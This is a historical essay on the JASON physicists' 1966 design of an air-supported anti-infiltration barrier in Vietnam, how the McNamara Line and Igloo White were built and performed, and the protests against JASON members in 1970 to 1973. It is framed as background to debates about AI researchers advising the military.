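# The JASON physicists, the McNamara Line and the debate over AI researchers advising the military

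## What JASON was and the barrier it designed in 1966

JASON is a group of mostly academic scientists who study defence problems for the US government, mainly in summer sessions. It formed around 1960. In the summer of 1966, as the Vietnam War escalated, some of its members designed a barrier of air-dropped mines, listening devices and air strikes to stop communist North Vietnam from sending troops and supplies into South Vietnam, which the United States was defending. Much of that traffic ran down the Ho Chi Minh Trail, a network of roads and footpaths through neighbouring Laos. Many of the scientists disliked the American bombing of the North and hoped the barrier would replace it. The Defense Department built a version of the barrier and kept bombing the North. AI researchers have faced a related question since 2017, when the Pentagon began Project Maven, a programme to apply machine learning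 to drone video. They too have had to consider whether scientists who help an armed force gain any say over how it fights.

Physicists founded and dominated JASON. *JASON in Europe* (Ienna and Turchetti, 2023) reports that Eugene Wigner and John Wheeler, who had both worked on the wartime atomic bomb, assembled the first members. They also sat with Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Charles Townes on a committee of senior advisers. Younger theorists such as Murray Gell-Mann and Marvin Goldberger joined from the leading universities. One physicist's wife suggested the name, after the Greek hero who led the Argonauts, and a member is called "a Jason".

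The Pentagon's Advanced Research Projects Agency (ARPA) funded JASON, at about half a million dollars a year by the mid-1960s. The Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a Pentagon-funded research centre, administered it. In *An Insider's Account*, Seymour Deitchman described the routine during his years on IDA's staff. Officials briefed the Jasons a few times during the academic year, and the Jasons chose problems that interested them and worked on them for about six weeks in the summer. ARPA paid for the studies as a block. The Jasons had to clear their topics with the Defense Department, but Deitchman never knew it to turn one down.

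Nobody ordered these scientists to work on Vietnam. Most of them had been drawn to JASON by missile defence and nuclear weapons. Using Gell-Mann's files, Bridger (2011) found in *Scientists and the Ethics of Cold War Weapons Research* that most of the forty-odd papers JASON produced in 1965 and 1966 were still on those subjects, and only six dealt with the war. Deitchman recalled that members turned to the war because of Operation Rolling Thunder, the seemingly endless bombing of the North that had begun in March 1965. They doubted that it was accomplishing anything and wanted to help the country find a way out. Goldberger, who chaired the steering committee until 1966, called the American military involvement "completely immoral".

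### The summer study of 1966

A second group of scientists had the same idea at the same time. George Kistiakowsky, a Harvard chemist and former science adviser to President Eisenhower, had been meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts, with colleagues from Harvard and MIT to look for ways to wind down the war. Four of them offered the Pentagon a summer of technical work. Kistiakowsky told a friend at IDA that he had "considerable misgivings" but would take part because "I know of no obviously better alternative."

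Robert McNamara, the Secretary of Defense, accepted in April 1966 and asked the scientists to study, among other things, a "fence" across the infiltration trails. *The Air War in North Vietnam*, a volume of the Pentagon's secret history of the war, later known as the Pentagon Papers, describes the arrangements. IDA took the contract and ran the study through its JASON Division. The participants, who eventually numbered 67, including 20 IDA staff, gathered at Wellesley, near Boston, on 13 June for ten days of briefings by the Pentagon, the CIA, the State Department and the White House, then split into smaller groups.

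One group, supervised by Carl Kaysen and E. Bright Wilson of Harvard, assessed the bombing. It concluded, mostly on economic grounds, that as of July 1966 the bombing had had "no measurable direct effect" on North Vietnam's ability to support the war in the South at its current level. North Vietnam was a farming country with little industry worth bombing, and it served mainly as a route for weapons made in the Soviet Union and China. The forces in the South needed so little from outside that a small fraction of the road network could carry it. Intelligence analysts estimated that the bombing had done about $86 million in damage by mid-July 1966, while in 1965 alone the North's allies had sent aid worth $250 million to $400 million. The group added that nobody in Washington had a method for linking bomb damage to the enemy's willingness to fight, so nobody could say whether any feasible level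 of force would work.

Robert Ginsburgh, a National Security Council staff member who also assisted the Joint Chiefs of Staff, objected that people could make such statements right up to the day North Vietnam sued for peace. He had a point about the forecast, but the record to date was harder to dispute. By September, the CIA and the Defense Intelligence Agency had themselves found no fuel shortage in the North after a summer of strikes on its oil depots.

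In the spring of 1966, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A Bad Idea in Vietnam, an Even Worse Idea Today*, the physicist Freeman Dyson heard a senior official with access to President Johnson muse about tossing in a nuclear weapon from time to time to keep the other side guessing. Dyson later named the speaker as General Maxwell Taylor. Dyson and three other Jasons, Robert Gomer, Steven Weinberg and S. Courtenay Wright, set out to analyse the consequences of using such weapons. *Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia* (IDA Study S-266, 1967) took three man-months. It deliberately left moral and political judgments out of the main analysis and argued on military grounds alone.

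The four concluded that nuclear weapons would bring no decisive advantage even if only the United States used them. Troops who moved in small groups under forest cover offered few targets. Nuclear blasts could block a trail by knocking down the trees around it, but the enemy could cut a new path within a month or two, and "a tree can only be blown down once." One nuclear weapon could replace about twelve ordinary sorties (single flights by one aircraft), so a nuclear version of the Rolling Thunder bombing campaign would use about 3,000 weapons a year. American forces were also vulnerable because they were crowded into 14 bases. If the Soviet Union or China supplied the other side with about 100 small warheads, a coordinated strike could essentially destroy the American ability to fight in Vietnam. In a short political chapter, excerpted in the Nautilus Institute's *Key Quotes from Tactical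 Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia*, the four called the likely political effects "uniformly bad" and possibly catastrophic.

It is unclear whether S-266 changed anyone's mind, though Jasons later cited it in their own defence. Deitchman heard no more talk of nuclear weapons after he returned to the Pentagon that autumn. But the Joint Chiefs asked for nuclear options again in February 1968, during the siege of the American base at Khe Sanh, and Dyson himself said he did not know whether the report had made any difference.

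### How the barrier was to work

The barrier was the constructive half of the summer's work. *Air-Supported Anti-Infiltration Barrier* (Deitchman, Fitch and colleagues, 1966, IDA Study S-255) proposed building it from weapons and devices that were already in production or close to it, so that it could start working within about a year. The study acknowledged that an air-laid minefield was not a new idea. Its additions were much deeper minefields (kilometres, where 100 to 200 metres was normal), constantly monitored sensors, and taking "the idea quite seriously".

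The plan had two zones. One, about 100 by 20 kilometres, crossed the footpaths and ran west into Laos from the southern edge of the demilitarised zone between North and South Vietnam. The other, about 100 by 40 kilometres, covered a stretch of Laos where the truck roads merged into fewer routes.

In the foot zone, aircraft would first drop mines over the valleys and slopes on either side of the known trails, to stop people opening new trails. The mine, called Gravel, was a small cloth-covered explosive that could blow off the foot of anyone who stepped on it. Paul Dickson, whom Bridger quotes, likened it to a piece of ravioli. "Button bomblets" the size of an aspirin would lie among the Gravel and only make a loud bang when stepped on, to reveal anyone walking there. Deitchman and colleagues estimated that a walker had about a 5 per cent chance (e⁻³) of crossing the field without setting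 one off, which is the chance of stepping on none when the average is three per crossing.

The main trails needed a different method, because the enemy could probably sweep mines off bare, well-trodden earth. When a platoon of 40 to 50 men trod on the bomblets, acoustic sensors hanging by parachute in the treetops would pick up the bangs and broadcast them by radio. The sensors were adapted from the buoys that the Navy dropped to listen for submarines. A patrol aircraft would monitor about 100 of them at once, day and night. When it detected a pattern of explosions, rather than a single bang, it would drop Gravel to pin the group down and call in strike aircraft. These would cover roughly half a square kilometre with cluster bombs, each of which scattered about 600 bomblets. The planners aimed to kill about 30 per cent of the group, presuming that the enemy would not keep accepting such losses.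 Aircraft would then reseed the area with mines.

Sensors spaced about a mile apart along the roads would detect a truck's engine noise at around 2,000 feet, and a patrol aircraft would direct a jet with 24 cluster bombs to the spot. The study estimated that one such load could destroy a convoy of ten trucks. At dusk the patrol aircraft would also scatter Gravel that went inert after a day, to make it hard for drivers to leave the road and hide. Reconnaissance aircraft would photograph the whole area every few days to look for new roads.

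| Monthly need | Foot zone | Vehicle zone | Figure in the study's summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gravel mines | 13 million | 5 million | 20 million |
| Button bomblets | 25 million | none | 25 million |
| Acoustic sensors | 800 | 800 | 1,600 |
| Cluster bombs | 3,250 | 6,500 | 10,000 |
| Strike sorties by F-4 jets | 180 | 270 | 500 |
| Cost per year | $340 million | $400 million | about $800 million |

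In the foot zone, aircraft would sow 50,000 mines per square kilometre over about 250 square kilometres, or 12.5 million mines, and would sow them again every month. The strike figures are based on an assumed 7,000 men a month on the trails, or about six platoons a day, and nine truck convoys a day on the roads. The cost estimate excluded new factories, the aircraft and any aircraft losses to enemy fire.

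The sensors' batteries lasted two weeks, so a supply of 1,600 a month would keep only about 800 working at any time, across two zones totalling 6,000 square kilometres. Each sensor could detect the sound of a button bomblet from about 200 feet, and so covered little more than a hectare. The barrier therefore depended on knowing which paths people used.

It also depended on who those people were. Deitchman and colleagues called the foot zone "virtually unpopulated". Elsewhere in the study they put the density of the whole region at no more than about 20 people per square mile, most of them from highland peoples such as the Bru. At that maximum density, about 15,000 people could have lived in the foot zone and about 46,000 in the two zones together. The true number may have been far lower, since many villages were deserted. The study contains no count of residents and no estimate of how many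 villagers the mines and bombs might kill. Its detection figures are based on the assumption that only "penetrators" would step on the mines. Microphones in the trees could not distinguish soldiers from farmers, and many of the porters on the trails were local people whom the North Vietnamese had hired or forced into service.

### The designers' own doubts

In the opening paragraph of their summary, Deitchman and colleagues warned that the enemy might find ways round the first version of the barrier within a few months. They expected such countermeasures "since we are pitting a technical system against highly determined and ingenious human beings". They described a "battle of the barrier", in which the United States would have to keep adding new mines and sensors to stay ahead, and they thought the first version not worth installing unless the improvements were already on order. Porters could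 walk ahead of the troops to clear the mines, they wrote, and soldiers could lay a bamboo walkway over them or fire mortars into the minefield to set off false alarms. Trucks could travel singly, which would multiply the strikes needed. Anti-aircraft guns along the roads worried the group most.

Even if the barrier held, men and supplies could still get through by other routes. The group estimated that a fishing fleet could smuggle in 100 men a day and that one cargo ship a month through Cambodia could carry the supplies.

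It would also be hard to tell whether the barrier was working. The communist main forces in the South numbered about 100,000, and 5,000 men arrived each month, so replacing them all took 20 months. They also had stockpiles of unknown size. Even a perfect barrier might show no result for months, and Washington might then give up on a system that worked, or fail to notice that the enemy had moved to another route. Deitchman recalled nearly forty years later that the scientists gave McNamara odds of about one in twenty before he decided to go ahead. S-255 does not include that figure, though its tone is consistent with it.

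The study's numbers are hard to reconcile with these warnings. The barrier group predicted near-certain detection of anything that moved on the roads and main trails, but noted that all its probabilities assumed no countermeasures. Bridger objects that the calculations lent "a veneer of scientific objectivity" to a hopeful assessment, while countermeasures were discussed only in words. Ginsburgh made a similar complaint at the time, writing that the group would have been much less enthusiastic if it had judged the barrier as strictly as it judged the bombing. He seems right, because the bombing group had faulted official analysts for having no way to connect physical damage to the outcome of the war, and the barrier group had no way to do this either.

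Many of the scientists meant the barrier as an alternative to bombing, and *The Air War in North Vietnam* presents it that way, but S-255 does not make it conditional on an end to the bombing. Deitchman and colleagues wrote that the barrier "would not necessarily replace current efforts" against infiltration and "would most likely be added to them." They suggested that if it succeeded, the United States might press harder for negotiations, step up the fighting in the South, or both.

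### Who designed it

Dyson later denied that the barrier was JASON's work, saying "this main barrier project wasn't ours" in a 1998 interview, Web of Stories' *Misconceptions about JASON in Vietnam*. He said that the real JASON was in California and that the barrier came from "JASON East", a higher-level group in Massachusetts that had borrowed the name because it shared JASON's administration.

This is partly true. "Jason East" was a real nickname for Kistiakowsky's Cambridge circle, which did much to get the study started and to persuade McNamara to listen. But the idea of a barrier came from Roger Fisher, a Harvard law professor, not from either group. In January 1966 he proposed a barrier of air-dropped mines, barbed wire and chemicals so that the bombing could stop, and his memo reached McNamara through John McNaughton, an Assistant Secretary of Defense. A separate team, working alongside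 JASON that summer, studied a physical fence along the border and found it much less attractive because of the terrain and the number of American troops it would need.

The air-supported barrier, by contrast, was JASON's work. The title page of S-255 has the words "JASON Division" and fifteen names, including Gell-Mann, Goldberger and Harold Lewis, who became JASON's chairman that year. The text refers to its own team as "Jason". Bridger shows that William Nierenberg, also on the title page, had been organising a JASON group on the Ho Chi Minh Trail at the spring meeting on the West Coast before the two circles joined forces. Deitchman recalled working out the basic scheme one afternoon at a girls' school in Massachusetts with five Jasons, including Henry Kendall, Fredrik Zachariasen and George Zweig. They wrote it up in detail at the main summer session, in an empty dormitory in Santa Barbara,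 California.

The Cambridge men's influence is clearer in the bombing report, through Kaysen and Wilson. Ienna and Turchetti credit that report to fifteen JASON scientists, including Gell-Mann, but they seem to have confused it with the title page of S-255. Dyson, who worked on nuclear weapons during the study, was recalling other people's work more than thirty years later. Jasons designed the version of the barrier that McNamara decided to build, although others had thought of a barrier first and he had asked for something like it.

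## How the barrier was built and what it did, 1966 to 1973

### McNamara's decision

The scientists briefed John McNaughton first, in late August 1966. He disliked the bombing study because its figures on casualties and infiltration were too uncertain for him to judge whether he was winning. Deitchman remembered him reacting as though the scientists had failed by not proving that his strategy worked. McNamara was easier to persuade. When a small group came to brief him a few days later, he cut them off, said he had read the report and opened it at pages he had marked. Most of his questions were about the barrier.

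On 6 September McNamara flew to Massachusetts to question some of the barrier's designers at the Cape Cod house of Jerrold Zacharias, an MIT physicist who had helped to start the summer study. They talked at length about how the North Vietnamese might defeat it. According to Deitchman, who was there, McNamara decided at this meeting to take the risk, even at odds of about one in twenty.

Deitchman recalled that McNamara backed the barrier because the money spent on bombing did not seem to be producing results, and the barrier was something new he could try. Its lower cost also helps explain the choice. In a draft memo to President Johnson that November, McNamara estimated that the air campaign against infiltration cost $250 million a month or more and had no significant effect on the war in the South. The barrier would cost about $1 billion a year. *The Air War in North Vietnam*, a Pentagon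 history, says the advice also mattered because it came from eminent weapons scientists who had not joined the academic critics of the war, and because they had endorsed an idea that McNamara himself had asked them to consider.

On 14 October McNamara told Johnson that the barrier might not work fully at first but that "it can be made effective in time", and that even the threat of an effective barrier could change the war in America's favour. He did not give odds of success in his recommendation. If Deitchman's memory is right, the President received a much more optimistic estimate than the scientists had given.

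By then the work had begun. On 15 September McNamara put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge of a new task force, which later took the cover name Defense Communications Planning Group. McNamara's instructions, quoted in Defense.info's *Tactical Success and Strategic Confusion*, were to "stop (or at a minimum substantially reduce) the flow of men and supplies". JASON had recommended further study, according to Brush's *The Story Behind the McNamara Line* (1996), but McNamara went ahead without it. Some Jasons stayed on to advise the task force. Deitchman carried McNamara's messages about the barrier to General William Westmoreland, the American commander in Vietnam.

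The military chiefs were cool or hostile. Admiral Ulysses Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific, called the barrier "impracticable" because of the troops, engineers and port capacity it would take. In April he had objected on similar grounds to an earlier, manned version, which he thought would need seven or eight divisions and up to four years. JASON's design avoided much of that objection by using aircraft instead of garrisons. The Joint Chiefs accepted the concept in principle, but they feared that it would be funded from their existing programmes and complained that nobody had analysed its costs. George Carver of the CIA doubted that air attacks in Laos could check infiltration without soldiers on the ground.

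Westmoreland had a different worry. After talking to him in October, McNaughton reported that Westmoreland "obviously fears that [the barrier] is designed mainly to justify stopping" Rolling Thunder. That same possibility had attracted many of the Jasons. Johnson authorised construction in January 1967 and gave the project the highest national priority.

### The fortified line

Under the programme, troops would hold a fortified line across the top of South Vietnam, just below the demilitarised zone, while sensors and aircraft covered the routes through Laos. On 7 September 1967, about three months after the project had leaked to the press, McNamara announced the fortified line at a press conference in Washington. It soon became known as the McNamara Line. The operation in Laos remained covert.

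The fortified line owed little to JASON. Deitchman and colleagues had allowed for a manned fence between their barrier and the sea only "if necessary". Westmoreland's headquarters planned a cleared strip 600 to 1,000 metres wide, filled with barbed wire, mines, sensors and watchtowers, with strongpoints and artillery behind it. The strip would run about 30 kilometres inland from the coast. Troops would block only the most likely routes in the hills beyond.

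Brush compares this plan to the Morice Line, the electrified fence that France built along Algeria's borders in the 1950s. The Morice Line cut infiltration by up to 90 per cent, but France used 80,000 combat troops to hold it, in open country where attackers were easy to see. By contrast, in November 1967 the United States had assigned about 7,600 Marines to the line in Vietnam, and the North Vietnamese already had a forested route around its western end.

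Marines and Navy engineers bulldozed an 11-kilometre stretch between the outposts of Gio Linh and Con Thien, clearing trees and any villages in the way. They built a base at each end and a third in between, often under fire. Marine commanders had opposed the scheme from the start because they wanted to keep their men mobile. One Marine officer said the barrier would have to extend "all the way to India" and that the enemy would probably still burrow under it. Westmoreland blamed the Marines for slow and careless work.

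In January 1968 North Vietnamese troops massed around Khe Sanh, a Marine base near the western end of the planned line, and Westmoreland diverted the line's sensors to defend it. That spring, soldiers near the demilitarised zone told reporters they had seen no work on the line for weeks. The Americans formally stopped construction in October and used the finished bases to support mobile operations.

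### From sensor to strike

The Laotian half, best known by its later code name Igloo White, stayed closer to the JASON design. By 1969, aircraft had dropped strings of sensors along the roads that North Vietnamese trucks took south through Laos. Some sensors hung from parachutes in the trees and picked up the sound of engines. Others were spikes that buried themselves up to the antenna, which looked like a weed. The spikes could detect the vibration of a vehicle about 100 metres away, or of a person walking about 30 metres away.

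A sensor picks up the truck and sends a radio signal to an EC-121R, a propeller aircraft packed with receivers and circling overhead. The aircraft amplifies the signal and relays it to the Infiltration Surveillance Center at Nakhon Phanom in Thailand, where two IBM computers combine it with signals from the rest of the string and with other intelligence. The order in which the sensors respond shows which way the truck is heading, and the gaps between the signals show how fast it is moving. Analysts use this to predict where the truck will be when an aircraft can reach it.

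They passed the prediction to an airborne command post, which alerted a forward air controller, a pilot who found the target and guided the attacking jets to it. On some missions, controllers at Nakhon Phanom skipped these steps and gave the jets a course, height and speed for bombing a spot on the road as the trucks reached it. Radio navigation let crews bomb this way in cloud or darkness, without seeing what they were hitting.

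Deitchman and colleagues had imagined patrol crews listening to the sensors and calling in strikes themselves. The computer centre had much more information, but the Seventh Air Force, which ran the air war from Saigon, usually kept control of the strike aircraft.

The other large departure from the plan was the failure of the foot barrier, which left only a system for hunting trucks. The barrier failed because its Gravel mines deteriorated quickly in the heat and humidity of Laos. S-255 had listed moisture resistance among the problems still to solve. Losing the foot barrier mattered a great deal because ordinary bombing was least effective against people on foot. McNamara had conceded in his draft memo of November 1966 that air attacks had no effect on troops using trails "virtually invisible from the air".

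The sensors were also thinly spread. The United States dropped about 20,000 in Laos over the whole operation, roughly the number that S-255 would have used in a single year. They lasted 30 to 45 days instead of the planned two weeks, which made up for part of the difference.

### What it achieved

The sensors were praised most for their use at Khe Sanh, which was not part of the original plan. From 22 January 1968, Navy aircraft dropped 316 of them around the base to show where the besiegers were gathering. The Marines distrusted the sensors at first but later credited them with 40 per cent of the intelligence reaching the centre that directed their artillery and air strikes. Colonel David Lownds, the base commander, thought that casualties "would have almost doubled" without them. Deitchman recalled that the officer who ran the artillery there had visited the scientists in Santa Barbara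 in 1966 and knew exactly how to use the devices.

Kenneth Case, a Jason, went further: "That's how the Marines got out of Khe Sanh." Heavy bombing and shelling killed the attackers, so it is hard to isolate what the sensors contributed. Lownds's view still deserves some weight because his own service had opposed the barrier. But finding attackers around a fixed base is much easier than cutting a supply network spread over thousands of square kilometres of forest.

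In Laos, the Air Force measured success by the number of trucks it destroyed or damaged. The Seventh Air Force claimed 46,000, including 19,000 in the 1970–71 campaign. Yet North Vietnam imported only about 6,000 trucks for all its needs between 1968 and 1970. Repair crews could return a damaged truck to the road, so pilots may have counted some trucks more than once. CIA analysts at the time cut the claims by as much as 75 per cent, which would leave about 11,500.

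The counts probably reflected some real losses. The Air Force historian Eduard Mark later found that claimed losses rose and fell with North Vietnam's truck imports, which would make sense if Hanoi was replacing trucks it had lost. Imports jumped in 1971, though Hanoi was also preparing an offensive for 1972.

The barrier's effect on the war depended on how much got through. American officials claimed that air strikes destroyed 80 per cent of the supplies that started down the trail, while the Vietnamese later put their losses at 15 per cent. Thomas Thayer, who worked on the war for ARPA, estimated that more than two-thirds arrived. If either the Vietnamese figure or Thayer's is right, the barrier fell far short of what S-255 had forecast for the roads.

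In October 1966 McNamara told Johnson that the road network could lose a third of its capacity and still supply the communist forces, even if the fighting doubled. Those forces needed more supplies after 1968, as larger regular units took over from guerrillas, so such a loss may have hurt them more than his estimate suggests. But Hanoi still supplied a major offensive in 1972.

Design and construction cost between $1 billion and $1.7 billion, and operations cost about $1 billion a year. The air strikes cost roughly another $18 million a week. S-255 had estimated that the vehicle zone, including bombs, would cost $400 million a year. Some of the overrun comes from items the estimate left out, such as the aircraft, but the United States still paid more for about half of the barrier than the forecast price of the whole. Melvin Laird, who became Secretary of Defense in 1969, told Congress that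 year that the barrier had not met its goals despite its high cost.

The designers were much better at predicting the enemy's response. North Vietnamese soldiers searched for the sensors and destroyed them, went round them or tried to fool them with false signals. Anti-aircraft guns, the threat that had worried Deitchman and colleagues most, drove the slow Navy aircraft away from the most heavily defended roads, and fast jets had to take over dropping the sensors there. The relay aircraft were also vulnerable. Much as S-255 had envisaged in its "battle of the barrier", the Americans kept introducing new sensors, including one that detected the electrical ignition of petrol engines. They continued the contest until early 1973 but did not close the trail.

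There appears to be no reliable count of the villagers whom the sensor-guided strikes killed or injured. Ienna and Turchetti describe the area around the trail as densely populated, whereas S-255 had treated its foot zone as almost empty. Neither description rests on a census. The mountains were thinly settled compared with the Vietnamese lowlands, but crews bombing by radio navigation could not check who was below.

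The bomblets in the cluster bombs sprayed steel balls when they exploded. Gravel mines were invisible to standard mine detectors, according to Brush, and their plastic fragments did not show up on X-rays. Unexploded bomblets from the wider American bombing of Laos kept killing people there for decades after the war.

### Why the bombing continued

Goldberger later complained, in a letter that Ienna and Turchetti quote, that the barrier had become an "add on, and not a substitute" for the bombing, and he blamed the military. He was right that the barrier did not replace the bombing. Johnson held the number of sorties against the North steady in November 1966, but during 1967, while Starbird's group was building the barrier, he approved strikes on steelworks, power plants and airfields that had been off limits. He ended Rolling Thunder in November 1968 to help peace talks, and the barrier was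 not a plausible reason for the halt. That same month the Air Force began a new bombing campaign in Laos, using Igloo White's sensors to find targets. Heavy bombing of the North resumed in 1972.

Goldberger's complaint is weaker as a claim that a bargain was broken, because no one had made one. Roger Fisher's original proposal had at least suggested a public statement that all bombing of the North would stop once infiltration and opposition to the barrier stopped. S-255, which carried Goldberger's name, set no such condition and foresaw this outcome. McNamara presented the barrier to Johnson as an alternative to more bombing. He also suggested a bombing halt, but as a separate step to encourage negotiations, and his draft memo that November described a substantial air campaign against infiltration as "clearly necessary and worthwhile".

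The Jasons could not have stopped the bombing. That decision was Johnson's, and the Joint Chiefs were telling him that the bombing was one of his two "trump cards". McNamara had far more access than any scientist, and he only managed to level off the bombing for a few months. Private protest had even less effect. Harold Lewis recalled that JASON once sent him to tell the highest Defense Department official he could reach that it wanted the war stopped. He "explained why the war was a dumb idea" to someone one level below the Secretary.

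The Jasons had some leverage in early September 1966, when McNamara wanted their design and had not yet appointed Starbird. They could have offered to keep helping only if he recommended a bombing halt along with the barrier. He might well have agreed, since he raised the idea of a halt with Johnson five weeks later, but Johnson could still have built the barrier and kept bombing. Once the Pentagon had the plan, which relied mostly on existing equipment, it could turn to other engineers. The Jasons who stayed on as advisers could still refuse further work or resign. At least one left. The summary of that physicist's oral history at the American Institute of Physics lists involvement in Vietnam questions and then "disillusionment leading to resignation".

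## Exposure and protest, 1970 to 1973

### Private dissent

Most of the advisers who quit over the war did so quietly, years before anyone protested against them. In the summer of 1967 the Jasons studied the barrier again and argued that the United States would have to stop bombing the North soon after the barrier began operating, a condition that S-255 had not set. McNamara told George Kistiakowsky, the Harvard chemist who had helped to start the 1966 study, that policy could not change until "the barrier proved itself militarily".

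That autumn the scientists advising Starbird's task force, many of them Jasons, discussed resigning together. In a letter that Bridger quotes, Fredrik Zachariasen recalled that nearly all of them had come to fear the government would use their work to escalate the war. Kistiakowsky warned McNamara that they might resign, but he and Henry Kendall opposed doing so jointly. Kistiakowsky thought each man should follow his own conscience. After McNamara lost his post, Kistiakowsky resigned alone, in January 1968. He told a colleague that this "doesn't mean that I have grown long hair and have become a 'peacenik.'" Most of the others stayed, and Johnson's decision in March not to run for re-election gave them a reason to wait.

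JASON was losing members too. By January 1968, Robert Gomer and David Caldwell had resigned and Freeman Dyson had offered to resign. Not every departure was a protest, since Caldwell went on advising the barrier task force. Ten members who had attended the 1967 summer session stayed away in 1968. The steering committee wondered whether members were paid too little and raised their pay.

In *Interview of Richard Blankenbecler* (1987), Blankenbecler told the historian Finn Aaserud how he had left JASON. His job in 1966 had been to look for ways through the barrier. At a meeting in 1968, Zachariasen and Murray Gell-Mann led a discussion of whether JASON's war work was ethical. Blankenbecler disagreed with them at first because he thought JASON could still do some good, but he later decided they were right and stopped attending. He had been a boy during the Nuremberg trials and had concluded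 from them that citizens must not support a government that does enough evil. He did not send a letter of resignation, partly because he did not want publicity.

Edwin Salpeter wrote to his fellow Jasons in May 1970, after American troops invaded Cambodia. He said he still believed in "working from within" in principle, but could not carry on with the Nixon administration. The science journalist Ann Finkbeiner, whom Bridger cites, estimated that as many as nine members resigned after the barrier's failure.

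### How JASON became known

On 30 March 1970 the Student Mobilization Committee, an antiwar student group, gave the anthropologist Eric Wolf photocopies of papers from the files of an anthropologist at a Californian university. The group published extracts three days later. The papers included minutes of a JASON summer study on Thailand, held in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in 1967. In the New York Review of Books that November, Wolf and Jorgensen described officials, physicists and social scientists discussing how to suppress an insurgency in Thai villages and whether to create a social-science version of JASON. When asked whether he wanted dialogue from the social scientists, one official said he wanted "tools".

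Gell-Mann's contribution became notorious. A French protest leaflet included in Weinrub's *European Confrontation Spoils Jason's Summer Vacation* (1972) quoted him as asking about the effect on villagers of "increasing police density or ear cutting or other negatives". The question was chilling even though he was asking whether researchers could measure such effects, not recommending mutilation.

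The leak caused more trouble among anthropologists than among physicists, but it put JASON's name and some of its work into print. A radical research group published a list of its members the same year. Ienna and Turchetti therefore exaggerate when they write that scientists worried about the war knew nothing about JASON until 1971.

The Pentagon Papers, which the New York Times began publishing in June 1971, revealed JASON's part in the barrier. They showed how many mines and cluster bombs the plan called for, and that JASON had condemned the bombing as ineffective. Readers knew other JASON reports only by their titles. "Tactical Nuclear Weapons in Southeast Asia" looked like a plan for using such weapons, although Dyson and his co-authors had argued against using them.

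### New York and Europe, 1972

In March 1972 activists from Scientists and Engineers for Social and Political Action (SESPA), a radical group linked to the magazine Science for the People, began picketing Columbia University's physics building every Wednesday. Five Jasons belonged to the university. On 24 April the activists joined professors from twenty New York colleges, and some Columbia students, in occupying the building for four days.

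In Science for the People's *Hasten, Jason, Guard the Nation* (1972), the organisers gave two reasons for the occupation: JASON's work and the intensified air war in Indochina. They said they did not want anyone fired and were appealing to the Jasons' consciences. Henry Foley, one of the five, thought the aim was to make them resign. He and another Columbia Jason, Malvin Ruderman, defended the group in a full-page advertisement in the student newspaper on 28 April. Demonstrators picketed Ruderman's apartment building in June and held a 24-hour vigil at Foley's home in August. Foley told Physics Today that he received a couple of poison-pen letters after the vigil.

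Gell-Mann was giving a series of lectures on quarks at the Collège de France in Paris. On 13 June, activists from the nearby research centre at Orsay asked him about JASON, the bombing of North Vietnam's dikes and the millions of bomb craters in Vietnam. "I am not free to answer," he said. According to Le Monde, he left the hall after 19 minutes and spoke to a much smaller audience in another room. The activists boasted that they had thrown him out of the building, while Physics Today reported that he managed to give a lecture and that college administrators escorted him to the street the next day. The accounts fit together best if there were two confrontations, on 13 and 14 June, and one of the activists' posters gives the later date.

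Demonstrators also confronted Sidney Drell that summer. In Rome in early July, he refused to denounce American policy but talked about JASON for ten minutes. The demonstrators left, and he began his physics lecture. About fifteen minutes later, a larger group came in with a bullhorn, and he gathered up his papers and left.

On 24 July Drell was due to lecture at a summer school in Cargèse, Corsica, where 20 of the 30 students present had signed a protest against scientists' membership of JASON. Someone had written on the blackboard that they would not let "the war professor S. Drell" speak until he denounced his part in it. Drell offered to discuss JASON after his first lecture, but the protesters wanted the discussion first. He asked those who wanted him to lecture to stand, and about five did. The director closed the school a week early, and most of the students complained that he had done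 so in an "authoritarian way".

In August almost all of the roughly sixty participants at a summer school in Varenna, Italy, signed a statement that named JASON and condemned scientists who had willingly involved themselves in the war. The campaign had spread beyond students, and the signatories included the presidents of the European and Italian physical societies. American physicists were much less willing to sign. At a conference near Chicago in September, only 21 of more than 700 participants did, and most of those were Europeans.

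The most violent confrontation was in Trieste, at a symposium from 18 to 25 September that also honoured the physicist Paul Dirac's seventieth birthday. About 300 people denounced five Jasons as war criminals. Eugene Wigner, who supported the war, replied, "I am flattered by your accusations. They are compliments for me." Protesters occupied the main lecture hall, and when the organisers tried to move the meeting to a guarded building, demonstrators fought the police. Ienna and Turchetti write that the symposium could not take place, but the American activists said it continued in a suburb while 100 riot police held back the protesters.

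The protesters made little distinction among the Jasons. Steven Weinberg, one of the five at Trieste, had helped Dyson write the case against nuclear weapons. The Orsay activists' poster named 43 "war professors" who had belonged to JASON as of 1970. It included Gomer, Blankenbecler and Salpeter, who had all left quietly, so the activists may not have known they were gone.

In December, SESPA's Berkeley chapter detailed its case against JASON in *Science Against The People* (Brown, Brown and colleagues, 1972). The booklet named members, reprinted the Pentagon Papers' account of the barrier and summarised conversations with several Jasons. Marvin Goldberger and Donald Glaser corrected drafts of their summaries. Kenneth Watson and Charles Townes objected that their summaries misrepresented them, but the activists still printed them, along with the objections.

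Harold Lewis, JASON's chairman, wrote to Charles Schwartz, the Berkeley physicist who led the chapter. He accused SESPA of ignoring "minimal standards of human decency" by publishing members' names and exposing them to harassment, including "anonymous phone calls threatening the lives of children". Schwartz and Martin Brown replied that JASON had "deliberately facilitated" the killing of millions of Asians, which they said justified naming its members.

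Their answer justifies publishing the names, which had been in print since 1970 and belonged to people advising a government at war, but it does not excuse threats against children. There is no evidence that SESPA made the threatening calls. Its members had, however, taken the protest to people's homes, which made it easier for others to go further.

### The arguments

The fullest debate took place in Physics Today. Jean-Marc Lévy-Leblond, a Paris physicist, asked the journal to publish the Varenna statement. The editor refused, saying he did not want to be a "scorekeeper", but invited a letter. The letter, *Protestors vs Jason*, by Cini, Dell'Antonio and colleagues, appeared in April 1973 with replies from Dyson and Drell.

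Many Jasons believed that they restrained the military from inside. Dyson wrote that if his nuclear study had no effect, he could have done no great harm, and if it had some effect, he could be proud of helping to avert "a human tragedy far greater even than the one we have witnessed". The Europeans thought this influence was an illusion. They asked whether the people of Indochina should be grateful that American aircraft had dropped "only" 7,550,800 tons of munitions on them since 1965. They also compared the advisers to French collaborators who claimed after the war to have saved some Jews. Hans Bethe, one of JASON's senior advisers, had objected to that comparison in private, and the Europeans moved it to the end of their letter.

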